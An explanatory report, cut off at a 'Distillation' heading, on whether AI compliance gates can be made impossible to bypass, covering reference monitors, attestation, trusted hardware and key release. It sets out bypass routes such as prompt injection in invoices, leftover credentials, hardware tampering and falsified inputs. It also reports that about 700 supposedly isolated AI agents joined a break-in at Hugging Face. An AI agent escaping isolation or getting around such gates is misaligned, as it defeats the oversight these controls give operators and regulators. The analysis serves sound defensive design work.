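# Can AI Compliance Be Made Technically Impossible to Bypass?

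## What does it mean for a compliance check to be non-bypassable, and against whom?

A compliance gate is a technical check that must pass before an AI model runs, or before an action it proposes takes effect. Interest in such gates has grown because AI systems now make payments, change databases and operate equipment, often faster than a person could step in. Most AI law, including the European Union's AI Act, still works largely through documents such as risk assessments, instructions for use and records for inspectors. Some engineers and policy writers want to turn parts of those laws into gates, and the more ambitious of them call the result "non-bypassable". The term comes from computer security, where it has a fairly strict meaning that depends on whom the gate has to stop.

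### A rule, a log and a gate

A company might let an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, pay its suppliers under a policy that a person must approve any payment above €10,000.

That policy could be a sentence in a manual, but the agent can then still send €50,000 without approval, and the sentence only gives grounds for blaming someone afterwards. It could also be a log, in which software records every payment and who approved it. The log makes a breach easier to find, but the money has gone by the time anyone reads the entry. Das (2026), in *Technical Enforcement of the EU AI Act and Global AI Laws*, notes that a log may hold excellent evidence one millisecond after an unauthorised act, but the act has still happened. The log may also be inaccurate. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, separates monitoring, which gives a regulator a report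 of what happened, from verification, which provides evidence that the report is true.

With a gate, the agent can prepare the payment but cannot send it. Separate software holds the credential that the bank accepts, and releases the payment only when a valid approval arrives. In Das's design, each approval carries a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the exact details of the payment, so an approval for €500 does not work for a different amount or recipient. Each approval works once. If the approval is missing or out of date, the software does not send the payment, which engineers call failing closed.

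Das, an independent inventor, posted the design to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, as an individual draft with no standing as a standard. The design would leave the manual and the log in place and add the gate only for high-stakes uses. Even there, the gate can confirm that an approval exists and matches the payment, but not that the approver read what they approved.

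### The reference monitor

The idea of a non-bypassable check goes back at least to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force on a problem that was then new. People with different security clearances wanted to share one computer, and any of them might write a hostile program. Anderson's panel proposed building on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The report requires the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it meets the first two requirements.

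Anderson showed how the requirements work together by applying them to a Honeywell computer of the time. The hardware resembled a reference monitor in that it confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs read and wrote files through the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check did not always run. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the other requirements. It was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too large to analyse, and people had already broken into it several times, so it was not tamperproof.

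Testing cannot prove that a compliance gate is non-bypassable. Anderson pointed out that a team hired to break into a system can reveal flaws, but if the team fails, the system's security is still unknown. (No such team was known to have failed.) Similarly, a demonstration in which a gate blocks a bad payment is evidence about only one path, so it can't establish that the gate is non-bypassable on every path.

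Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder named the second requirement complete mediation, the term still used. In their words, "every access to every object must be checked for authority" (reproduced in Levchenko 2017, *Principles*). They meant this to cover start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and they were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. For the payment agent, the check must therefore cover the overnight batch job, the maintenance account, and the supplier whom someone approved in March but whose bank details changed in April. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the requirement was difficult to meet because it is negative, so the designer has to rule out every unauthorised act, including the ones nobody has thought of.

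Any claim of non-bypassability depends on complete mediation. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that this principle had "failed to thrive", while some of the other 1975 principles, such as giving each program the fewest privileges it needs, had become staples of the profession.

### Non-bypassable by whom?

Anderson's procedure for building a secure system starts with deciding which threats the system must withstand. The report also lists conditions that the reference monitor depends on but does not provide: the system must have correctly identified its users, someone must guard the machine and its storage, the communication lines must be protected, and the hardware must work.

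A claim of non-bypassability must specify the effect that the gate controls, the adversary, and what that adversary controls. The claim is then roughly that an adversary with that control has no path to the effect except through the gate. If any of the three is unspecified, the claim is too vague to be true or false.

Engineers who specify gates in detail tend to accept this. Das writes that the security property holds only for effects that pass through the gate, and gives the counterexample of an agent with a second, direct connection to the same outside service. Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, specify how a permission for one exact action should be issued and used up, and they tested an implementation on financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission produced exactly one transfer. That is a good result for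 the gate's internal logic, but trials at the gate can't show whether the company has another way to reach the bank. Wu and colleagues exclude complete mediation and "global non-bypassability" from what their specification establishes, because both depend on how someone deploys it.

The payment gate shows how much the middle blank matters. Suppose it runs on the company's server and holds the only credential the bank currently accepts.

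The gate holds against a careless employee, who controls a login and the instructions typed to the agent. This protection is useful because carelessness causes many costly errors, but it is the easy case. Anderson complained that commercial systems in 1972 had exactly this kind of control, built to contain accidents by designers who assumed nobody would attack on purpose.

Now suppose the adversary is the company itself, which finds approvals slow and wants to spend less on them. It owns the server, employs the administrator, chose the €10,000 threshold and signed the contract with the bank. Without any technical skill, it can raise the threshold to a million, tell a junior clerk to approve everything, or ask the bank for a second credential. A gate on the company's own server therefore constrains the company no more than a written rule would. Das concedes that the separation between the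 parts of the draft's demonstration software does not establish that an administrator with full control of the process is shut out. Moving the check to the bank would change this, because the company cannot edit the bank's software.

A claim that the gate is secure against criminals has to specify what the criminal controls. A criminal who hides instructions in an invoice, an attack known as prompt injection, may get the agent to request a fraudulent transfer. That criminal controls only what the agent requests, so the gate still refuses the payment. One who steals an approver's credentials gets through the gate with an approval that looks valid, without bypassing it. One who takes over the administrator's account has the same technical powers as the company.

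A state can order companies to cooperate, and it can interfere with equipment before the buyer switches it on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a data centre in which rival countries could check each other's AI work. The countries would need confidence that none of the many firms in the chip supply chain, among them NVIDIA, TSMC, Micron and Intel, had planted a weakness. Most security work can ignore hidden flaws like these, but here the likely adversaries are capable of planting them. An ordinary payment gate offers almost no protection against a state, which hardly matters for supplier invoices but matters a great deal for a treaty on AI development, where the state is the main adversary.

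### When the gate restrains the owner

The company's case looks so different from the employee's because a compliance gate restrains the owner of the machine for somebody else's benefit, which the 1972 framework did not have to deal with. The Air Force owned the computers in Anderson's report and wanted the monitor to work, so it could post guards, vet programmers and choose its hardware with that in mind. With a compliance gate, the owner being restrained also looks after the things on Anderson's list that were taken for granted. It issues the accounts, locks the building, runs the network and replaces the broken parts.

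This section distinguishes four roles. The *operator* is whoever controls the machine on which a model runs. The *provider*, under the AI Act, develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system under its own authority. The *regulator* is the public body that wants assurance that the others are following the law. If our company buys its payment agent from a software firm and runs it in its own server room, the software firm is the provider and our company is both deployer and operator. If our company rents the servers from a cloud company, the cloud company controls the physical machine and becomes an operator too, and our company may want protection from it.

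Much of the recent research on reference monitors for AI treats the owner as trusted. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which studies AI agents as a kind of operating system, finds that the monitor must sit outside the model because a rule in the prompt arrives in the same input as the untrusted data, which can override it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) adds that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act, and relies on isolating the agent to ensure this. Both points seem right, but in both papers the untrusted party is the agent, and whoever built the isolation wants it to work. A guarantee against the agent therefore doesn't extend to an owner who can remove the isolation.

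Computers have been designed to restrict their owners before. The "Trusted Computing" projects of the early 2000s drew objections because they let vendors control what people did with their own computers, as Singh, Cobbe and colleagues recount in *Enclaves in the Clouds*. The technology's current form, the trusted execution environment (TEE), is a region of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. Cloud companies mostly sell it as a way to protect customers from the cloud company itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers using the same isolation to help regulators, treaty bodies and auditors check claims about AI work, and judges that on AI chips it still needs research and development before it is good enough for that.

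The *trust boundary* is the line around the hardware, software and people that must behave correctly for a gate to hold. The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware, firmware and software inside that line whose failure would break the guarantee. If the gate only has to stop a careless employee, the boundary can include the company's whole server and its administrator. If it has to stop the company itself, both must be outside the boundary, and the company must be unable to alter whatever remains inside. What remains should also be small, for the reason Anderson gives. Singh and colleagues report that designers first meant TEEs for compact jobs such as managing keys, but developers now put entire operating systems in them, which generally weakens the assurance.

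### Two positions

*A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance*, a contributor's post on Futurium, the European Commission's discussion site, makes the boldest claim for compliance gates. It lists the parties that AI governance currently has to trust, including the operator, who might secretly swap one model for another, and claims that execution-time governance "eliminates every one of these trust dependencies". In this design, a "compute plane" runs the model and may be entirely hostile. A separate "authority plane" holds the decryption keys, signing powers or release tokens that an output needs to have any effect, and releases them only after verifying every condition. *The Technical Blueprint for EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes a similar split and calls compliance under it "technically non-bypassable" at the moment of output release. Das discloses pending patents on the blueprint's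 framework in *Solving the Cross-Border Paradox* (2026), which is a reason to read the claims carefully but not to dismiss them.

The Futurium post relies on a comparison with HTTPS, the protocol that lets a browser and a website communicate safely over an untrusted network. The comparison is weaker than it looks because HTTPS protects two willing parties from someone in between, while a compliance gate has to restrain one of the parties. HTTPS does not stop a website's owner from misusing what visitors send. It also depends on certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for a site's identity. Remy Wehrung, commenting under the post in June 2026, asked who would fill that role for AI, whether it would be a public or private body, who would pay for it, and what would happen if someone compromised its keys. Wehrung proposed a shared ledger run by many institutions, which would still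 require trust but would spread it among them.

On the opposing view, a gate shifts trust to chip makers, the owners of the buildings where the chips sit, and whoever holds the keys. *Verifiable Off-Chain Governance* (2025) states that relying on a TEE means assuming that the manufacturer has built in no back door and that the keys used to sign its reports stay secret. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which uses TEEs to run safety tests on AI models, acknowledges that its method still depends on trusted hardware suppliers. Singh and colleagues add that customers also rely on cloud companies to set up the technology correctly, and that these companies gain market power as more customers do so.

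Moving trust can still be worthwhile, because a regulator may have much better reasons to trust a chip maker with a reputation to lose than a firm that saves money by cheating. But the benefit depends on who the new trusted party is, and the proposals leave this oddly open. A companion post on Futurium, *Mythos-Class AI and the Governance Crisis*, places the authority plane under "sovereign or operator-controlled governance". If the operator controls the authority plane, it can release whatever it likes, and the regulator is back to trusting the operator.

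The first position holds against an operator only if the effect is impossible to produce without the key and the key is held by someone the operator cannot instruct. A bank transfer can meet both conditions, because the bank has to act before any money moves. An AI model that answers a question on its operator's own computer normally meets neither. The answer is already on the machine, so an outsider has nothing left to release unless the model runs in a part of the machine that the operator cannot read.

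## How does a gate inside a trusted boundary work, and what does attestation prove?

A gate on bank transfers needs sound logic and sole control of the credential that the bank accepts. A gate on a model in the operator's own server room also needs hardware that shuts the operator out of part of the machine, and a way for an outsider to check that it does.

### One payment through the gate

Das's draft, dated September 2026, describes the logic in enough detail to trace a single payment through it. Suppose the company's agent wants to pay a supplier €24,000, which is above the €10,000 threshold.

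Before anything happens at the bank, the agent records the payment as what Das calls a candidate act. The record contains the operation, recipient, purpose, requesting system, policy version in force, expiry time and a number that never repeats. Software then puts the record into a standard form, so that the same payment always produces the same string of characters, and computes the digest from that string.

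The record goes to a validator that runs separately from the model. The validator checks whether anyone has revoked the agent's permission, whether the policy allows this operation for this purpose and this recipient, and whether the payment needs human approval. This payment does, so it waits until a manager has reviewed the amount and recipient and approved it. The approval includes the digest. If every check passes, the validator issues a signed authority for this payment alone, containing the digest, an expiry time and the identity of the one checkpoint that may act on it. Das recommends also tying the authority to a key, so that a thief who copies the authority cannot use it.

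That checkpoint, which Das calls the finality sink, sits where the effect occurs, in this case directly in front of the bank's payment interface. It recomputes the digest from the payment it is about to send and compares the result with the digest in the authority. It also checks the signature, the expiry time, the policy version and whether anyone has used the authority before. If every check passes, it marks the authority as used and then sends the payment.

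Checking twice matters because the payment could change between validation and the transfer of money. Malware on the company's network might replace the supplier's account number after the manager has approved. The altered payment has a different digest, so the checkpoint blocks it. The second check only catches changes made after approval. If a forged invoice put the wrong account number into the original request and the manager missed it, every digest matches and the money is sent, unless the policy also has a list of permitted recipients.

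If the agent submits the approved payment a second time, the checkpoint refuses it because the authority is already marked as used. Marking the authority and sending the payment have to happen together, because otherwise two simultaneous requests could both find it unused. This is routine within one database but harder across a network. If the connection drops after the request goes out, the checkpoint cannot determine whether the bank has paid. Sending the request again risks paying twice, and not sending it risks not paying at all. A common remedy is to attach a unique number so that the bank can recognise a repeat, but that requires the bank's cooperation. Das lists this among several remedies and does not claim that a local check solves the problem for every internet request.

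In Das's example of revocation, the validator issues an authority at 10:00, the company revokes the agent's permission at 10:03, and the agent presents the authority at 10:04. To handle this, the company raises the policy's version number, say from 204 to 205, and the checkpoint rejects any authority that carries the old number. This cancels every outstanding authority at once, including those the company did not mean to revoke, and it works only if the checkpoint receives the new number promptly.

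If the checkpoint cannot reach the server that holds the current number, it should fail closed, meaning it blocks the payment, which can then wait in a queue or go to a person. A fault in the gate therefore stops the company's payments, and an attacker who cannot steal money may still be able to cause such a fault. A day's delay is tolerable for supplier invoices. In industrial control, doing nothing can be dangerous, so the draft lets such a system move to a predefined safe state instead.

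### The sole-path condition

None of this protects the company if there is another, uncontrolled path to the bank's payment interface, so Das requires that no such path exist before anyone claims the property.

In Das's example of an existing payment system, the payment interface stays the same, and the gate "changes who possesses authority to invoke it". Installing the gate therefore largely means taking credentials away from everything else, such as the agent, the old batch job and the finance director's laptop. A company can put a gate in front of old software without rewriting it, and can start with payments and add data exports later. But the gate cannot detect a credential left in place by mistake, so someone has to check all of the company's systems to establish that none remain outside the gate.

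Das has published demonstration code and acknowledges that it covers little. Version 0.1.0 is a Python program that runs a privacy scenario with invented records, in which a customer asks where an order is. It binds each authority to one act and refuses replays, but it does not implement every AI Act control in the draft. It also lacks production-grade key management, hardware isolation, formal verification and full protection against the dropped-connection problem. The draft gives no general figure for delay, and Das says each deployment has to measure its own. In a sister draft about phone assistants, *Secure and Privacy-Preserving AI Interoperability under Article 6(7)*, Das (2026) describes the timing figures as "illustrative engineering estimates" unless they come from a specified implementation.

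### Other designs from 2026

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a similar arrangement. A planner proposes actions, a gateway allows or denies them, an "effector" carries them out and a recorder keeps a sealed history. Only the effector holds credentials that can change anything, and it must get a receipt from the recorder before each change. Under these conditions, Rhodes and Kang prove that every change inside the boundary leaves a record. The proof assumes something very like Das's sole-path condition, so the guarantee fails if a credential leaks.

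They built a prototype on one machine, which added about 2.7 milliseconds per run. This was an increase of 65.9% for a trivial action lasting 4.1 milliseconds and 4.4% for a batch of 50 run in parallel, but the delay matters little when a model takes seconds to answer. The prototype also rejected every injected record of an action that had skipped the gateway and every record that had been altered afterwards, in 10,000 trials of each. Rhodes and Kang point out that these results show that the mechanism works, not that it is secure, because the trials didn't include an attacker who can forge the gateway's signature.

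Wu and colleagues split the rules into a root policy, which sets the limits, and an operational policy, which can tighten those limits but not loosen them. This could suit a regulated company, because a regulator could write the root policy and leave the operational policy to the company, though someone would still have to stop the company from replacing the root policy. Their small test program for money transfers gave the expected result in all 34 fixed cases and all 15 checks on how permissions expire, change and get used up. In 100 races between using a permission and revoking it, no transfer went through after a revocation. They make no claims about speed.

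Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, puts the check inside the model's text generation. A language model scores every possible next token, a word or part of a word, and then picks one. Sharma's gate runs in a TEE and sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity, so the model cannot write an action that the policy's grammar excludes. Sharma has not measured the design on real hardware, and its delay of under one millisecond is a target. The evidence so far is an automated check of a simplified model of the design, with 324 distinct states, which found no violations. Sharma acknowledges that if a harmful action fits the grammar, the system would carry it out and sign a record showing no violation.

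In all these designs, the checkpoint can cause the effect but does not do so until the conditions are met. Das (2026), in a separate draft from August, describes an advanced form in which the checkpoint is cryptographically unable to complete the act until the authority supplies some missing material. A similar idea can work for a model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces), but only if the operator cannot read the missing material off its own machine.

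### Shutting the operator out of its own machine

On an ordinary server, the administrator can read everything. Programs run on top of an operating system, and on a rented machine that usually runs on top of a hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into several virtual ones. Each layer can inspect the memory of the layers above it. A gate made only of software cannot escape this, because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains, the administrator can load other software that disables or bypasses it. (Pattern Labs is an AI security company, and Anthropic develops the Claude models.)

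A TEE moves the protection into the processor. In the common design, the processor encrypts the protected memory with a key that it generates and keeps in registers that no software can read. The hypervisor still allocates memory and passes data, but it can read only ciphertext. The processor also disables the debugging tools that would let someone pause the program and inspect it.

Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single, specially written program. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) considers these confidential virtual machines more promising for AI governance because they run ordinary software and cloud companies already sell them.

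The operator can still see which parts of memory the program accesses and can switch the machine off. Switching it off does not let the operator use the model without the gate, as long as the model cannot run anywhere else.

### From power-on to a signed report

A remote regulator can't see any of this. Over a network, a confidential virtual machine running the approved gate looks the same as an ordinary server running an imitation of it. Attestation is supposed to let the regulator tell them apart.

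The process begins with measured boot. When a machine starts, code built into the chip loads the firmware, which loads a small program called the bootloader, which loads the operating system, which starts the application. Before each handover, the machine computes a digest of the next component and folds it into a protected register:

new value = hash(old value, digest of the next component)

Software can add to this register but cannot set it to a value of its choice. If the operator installs a doctored bootloader, its digest enters the register before the bootloader runs, and nothing that runs later can remove the digest. The final value, called the measurement, therefore depends on every component in the sequence and on their order.

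The measurement needs a signature that the operator cannot forge. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and issues certificates that link the chip's signing keys to the manufacturer's own. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on Intel's TDX. The processor produces a report with a code that protects it from tampering as it passes through the operator's software. An Intel program on the same machine checks the code and converts the report into a "quote", signed with a key that outsiders can trace to Intel.

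A genuine quote may still be out of date. The operator could run the approved gate on Monday, save the quote and present it on Friday while running something else. To prevent this, the verifier first sends a nonce, a random number used once, and the confidential virtual machine places it in the report before signing, so a quote containing Friday's nonce cannot date from Monday. The report can also include the digest of a public key that the virtual machine has just created, which lets the verifier send messages that only that virtual machine can read. Without this key in the report, an operator could forward the nonce to a machine running the approved gate, then use a different machine for the rest of the exchange.

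If the quote is valid, the regulator knows that a genuine chip launched a confidential virtual machine with a particular measurement, and that the chip signed the report after the regulator sent the nonce. This assumes that nobody has extracted the chip's key. The quote doesn't cover anything in the building other than the virtual machine that produced it.

Large models run mostly on GPUs, which are separate devices with their own memory, so the protection must cover them too. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode that starts the GPU in a protected state, encrypts its traffic with the main processor and has it sign its own report. The operator decides which GPU to connect, so the confidential virtual machine must check that report before it trusts the device. Chantasantitam and colleagues include the result in the main quote so that the verifier can check the processor and the GPU together.

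### Releasing the key only to the gate

Attestation by itself only provides information. An operator that fails the check can go on running the model and ignore the complaint. With key release, an operator that fails the check has no working model to run. A full version would go like this:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and gives the operator only the encrypted file. The decryption key goes to a key service that the operator does not control.
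2. The owner or the regulator approves a version of the gate software and enters its measurement in the key service's rules.
3. The operator starts that software in a confidential virtual machine. The gate creates a fresh pair of keys in protected memory and asks the key service for a nonce.
4. The gate returns a quote containing its measurement, the nonce and the digest of its new public key, along with the GPU's report.
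5. The key service checks all of these. If they are in order, it encrypts the decryption key with the gate's public key and sends it.
6. The gate decrypts the weights in protected memory and loads them onto the GPU over the encrypted link. From then on, every request enters through the gate and every answer leaves through it.

If the operator edits the gate to release every answer unchecked, the gate's measurement changes, so the key service does not release the key and the model stays encrypted. Running the approved gate on a machine without a TEE also fails, because that machine cannot produce a valid quote. Intercepting the key on its way to the gate doesn't help, because only the gate can decrypt it. As long as the hardware holds and no unencrypted copy exists, the operator cannot run that model without the gate. No other method in this field restricts a machine's owner as much. Like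 the bank transfer, the model's answer now depends on a key that belongs to someone else.

The components already exist. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe cloud services that decrypt data only when an attested TEE requests it. Their design is meant to protect users' data and to let a developer place a model with a cloud company or on a customer's premises without revealing the weights. It suits compliance well because it is already built to keep out whoever runs the machine.

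Key release fits less well when a developer runs its own model, because the developer already has the weights from training and could use them without the key to an encrypted copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a stricter arrangement for models with dangerous capabilities, in which the weights stay isolated from the start of training and even their owner cannot read them directly. They cite a report by RAND, a research organisation, that recommends generating the encryption key inside the TEE and auditing all the code that runs there. A developer would have to accept a similar arrangement before key release could constrain it, and a single insecure backup of the weights would let it bypass the control.

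The key service also cannot take back a key. It can refuse the next request, but a gate that already has the key can keep working until someone restarts it. If the rule changes, the old gate will keep enforcing the old rule for as long as the operator leaves the machine running. The gate could discard the key every hour and request it again, but it would then stop working whenever the key service was down.

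### What the protection costs

Few operators would accept a gate that halved the capacity of their GPUs. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how the protection affects performance. They ran each workload with it on and off in June, using the same server with eight B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of technology, and they assumed it was secure.

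| Workload on B200 GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| One GPU, patched software | under 1% |
| 229-billion-parameter model, four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| Same model, eight GPUs | about 3% |
| Same model, eight GPUs, short answers | about 14% |
| One GPU, software as shipped | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Protection adds almost no time to the model's arithmetic, and nearly all the slowdown comes from communication. Sending one instruction from the main processor to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. Software that sends instructions one at a time may need nearly 200 for each step of writing an answer. Bundling them into a single instruction removes most of the slowdown. In a test program, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long without bundling and 1.04 times as long with it.

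The 34–39% penalty arises because standard software copies each result back while the GPU works on the next step, and confidential mode makes the GPU wait for the copy. Asad and Grunseid's patches fix this, but the main software packages do not yet include them by default. Software cannot remove the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs, which accounts for most of the penalty for short answers and all of the penalty for training. One training set-up with lower-precision numbers took 24% longer, well outside the headline range. A developer that wanted to keep its weights encrypted from the start would have to accept the training penalty.

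Asad and Grunseid did not measure start-up, attestation or models spread over several servers, where confidential mode also blocks a fast route for moving data. The low overhead figures therefore apply only to answering questions on one well-configured server. In that setting, overhead is no longer a convincing reason to refuse a gate.

### What a valid report leaves open

The measurement covers only what the designers chose to measure, usually the software at launch. Suppose the payment gate reads its threshold from a settings file after it has started. The company could change €10,000 to €1,000,000 in that file, restart the machine and still get a valid quote, because the program has not changed. It could alter the list of permitted recipients in the same way. Designers can prevent this by measuring the settings too. In Sharma's design, the TEE checks a digest of the current policy at regular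 intervals, and Chantasantitam and colleagues' system measures the models, data and settings used in each task.

Large datasets are harder to verify because training data often sits on an ordinary disk, where the operator can alter it at any time, and training software reads the records in random order. Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each record as it enters protected memory and combine the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on their order. A verifier can then compare the combined hash with that of the dataset the developer declared.

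A gate can change after launch if it downloads new code or an attacker exploits a bug to take control of it. Neither necessarily changes the launch measurement, so a fresh quote may look the same as the old one. Designers also reuse attestation results to save time. Sharma says a remote attestation takes more than 200 milliseconds and, in a hospital example, repeats it only once a minute. Das lets one attestation cover many acts for a short period.

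Even a complete and current measurement only identifies the software, without showing what it does. If the approved gate has a bug that skips the approval step for payments in dollars, attestation will still confirm that the approved gate is running. Gloria Z gives the example of someone who runs a personal assistant in a TEE on Amazon's cloud and verifies that it is the right software. The attestation is correct, but the data still leaves the protected machine because the owner set up the assistant to use Claude, so it sends every prompt to Anthropic's servers, outside the TEE.

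Someone therefore has to read the source code, build the program from it and check that the result matches the measurement in the quote. Companies with secret code will not want to publish it, so a regulator may have to rely on an auditor. The auditor must also decide whether the code expresses the legal rule correctly, which is often harder than finding bugs.

Property attestation reduces how much a regulator has to inspect. A regulator may not care exactly which model a company uses, as long as the model reached an agreed score on a safety test. In the system that Chantasantitam and colleagues propose, the confidential virtual machine runs the test and includes digests of the model, the test and the result in the quote. The regulator compares these with reference values from an authority it trusts, and never has to see the weights. The prototype, which used Intel's TDX and an NVIDIA H100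 GPU, added less than 11% overhead to common operations. The researchers also checked the protocol with an automated proof tool, assuming that the chips work as described and that nobody attacks them physically. The method suits duties that can be checked by a measurable result, but people still have to decide whether the test was a good one.

### Proofs instead of trusted hardware

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust the chip maker. The operator commits to one model by publishing a digest of its weights. With each answer, the operator supplies a mathematical proof that the answer came from running those weights on that question. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and producing a false proof is infeasible on any hardware.

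The obstacle is speed, because producing the proofs slows a model down by several orders of magnitude, as Gloria Z reports. Even at a factor of 1,000, an answer that normally takes five seconds would take about 83 minutes, whereas the 3% slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured for a TEE would add 0.15 seconds. Chantasantitam and colleagues judge that the zero-knowledge methods proposed so far do not match TEEs on efficiency, scale, versatility and security taken together. A regulator could reduce the computation by demanding proofs for a few randomly chosen answers afterwards, but this would be an audit rather than a gate, since the answers would already have been released.

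Even if proofs took less computation, they would not replace key release. A bank could refuse any payment request that arrived without a proof, but Rhodes and Kang note that proving a computation was correct does not show that anyone authorised the action. The operator also normally needs the weights in readable form to produce a proof, so it can run the model without producing one and use the answer itself.

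## By which routes can an operator get around a gate?

A company that finds its payment gate too slow can bypass it without breaking its cryptography. It could let staff use a different tool, buy from a provider that has no gate, or feed the gate false information. The table lists seven routes, assuming the gate's software has no bugs.

| Route | Who could take it | What they must control | Assumption that fails | Would anyone notice? |
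|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated path in the same organisation | Any employee, or the company itself | A leftover credential or a personal phone | The gate is the only path to the effect | Rarely, unless the employer looks |
| Different model or provider | Any customer | A budget | Every provider applies the same gate | The old provider sees a customer leave, but not why |
| Move to another jurisdiction | A company that can work abroad | A foreign branch or rented servers | The rule applies wherever the model runs | Perhaps, if the results come back to the regulated market |
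| Open-weight model | Anyone with suitable hardware | A downloaded copy | The model cannot run without the gate | Almost never |
| Stolen or distilled capability | Theft: an insider, criminal or state. Distillation: a rival developer | Theft: readable weights. Distillation: many accounts with the provider | Only approved holders have the capability | Theft: perhaps not. Distillation: often, but late |
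| Tampering with the machine | An operator with specialist skills | The hardware | The chip keeps out its owner | An inspector might, but a remote check might not |
| False information fed to the gate | An employee or the company | The records that the gate reads | The gate's inputs are true | Only if someone compares them with another source |

An AI agent can also look for a way around its controls. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that about 700 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

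### Ungated use at work

An employee with a phone can use an AI model that has no connection to the company's gate. Some of the better evidence on how common this is comes from *Oh Behave! The 2026 Cybersecurity Attitudes And Behaviors Report* (2026), a survey of 5,000 adults in the United States, Britain, India, Brazil and Singapore by the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US nonprofit, and the security company CybSafe. Of those who use AI at work, 32% had shared sensitive company information with an AI tool without their employer knowing, and 43% said their employer had not clearly explained what they may share. The previous year's survey found that 43% had shared such information without their employer knowing, but it covered a different set of countries, so the drop may not mean that people have become more careful.

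Employers often have few AI controls for staff to bypass. ISACA, a professional association, polled more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, security and privacy. Its *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 90% believed employees in their organisation use AI, but only 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy and 25% had no active policy. In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape*, only 36% of respondents said people approve most AI-generated actions before they happen. Many of the other organisations would have to introduce an approval rule before a gate could enforce one.

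Commercial surveys mostly report higher numbers. In a poll of 1,020 employees by Resume Now, a careers company, 76% had used AI tools they found themselves (Human Resources Director, *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*, 2026). According to Okta, an identity software company quoted in the same article, 52% of workers use tools their employer hasn't approved. In a survey for the software firm PagerDuty, two thirds of office workers admitted secretly using banned tools (Udinmwen, *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, 2026). At the low end, Lenovo's survey of 6,000 employees found that between a fifth and a third used AI outside the IT department's control (Help Net Security, *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*).

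Much of this spread comes from differences in the surveys' questions. In the Resume Now poll, 52% of workers said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones, so many of the 76% probably broke no rule. None of the surveys included a question about getting around a technical gate. Roughly a third seems a fair working estimate of the share of AI users who hide something important from their employer, but it concerns data sharing, and gates often control other things.

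For payments, the risk is smaller than these figures suggest. An employee who pastes an invoice into a chatbot gets advice, but has no credential that the bank accepts. Hiring is harder to protect because the rule is about how a manager reaches a decision, while the gate controls an entry in a database. Das describes a gate that keeps a job application at "pending" until a person has reviewed the AI's proposed rejection. A manager could ask a chatbot on a phone to rank the applicants and then type in the rejections by hand. The outcome for the applicants would be the same, and the database would record a human decision.

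### Another provider or another country

An operator can avoid one provider's checks simply by buying from another. In *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, an Associated Press report, Chan (2026) writes that Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 are gaining ground in the United States, where some see them as cheaper and more efficient than American ones. A company that switches to save money also leaves behind any checks its old provider applied, possibly without having thought about them.

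Providers do not all choose the same checks. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Whether or not Anthropic was right about its own models, OpenAI's controls did not apply to them. A provider that adopts an expensive gate alone could lose customers who object to the price or the delay.

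A company can also move the work abroad. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, want countries to coordinate their rules to prevent regulatory arbitrage, where companies choose the country whose rules suit them best. A gate does not prevent this, because it enforces whatever rules someone loads into it. Das proposes a separate "governance profile" for each jurisdiction, all running on the same mechanism. An EU profile might require human approval for a decision that a Japanese profile lets through, since Japan's law is lighter and puts more weight on promoting AI.

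The AI Act applies to some work done abroad, because it covers foreign companies when people in the EU use their systems' output. But a regulator who receives a credit score or a translated contract from a foreign office first has to find out that an AI system produced it. If the company downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, there may be no outside provider to ask.

### Distillation

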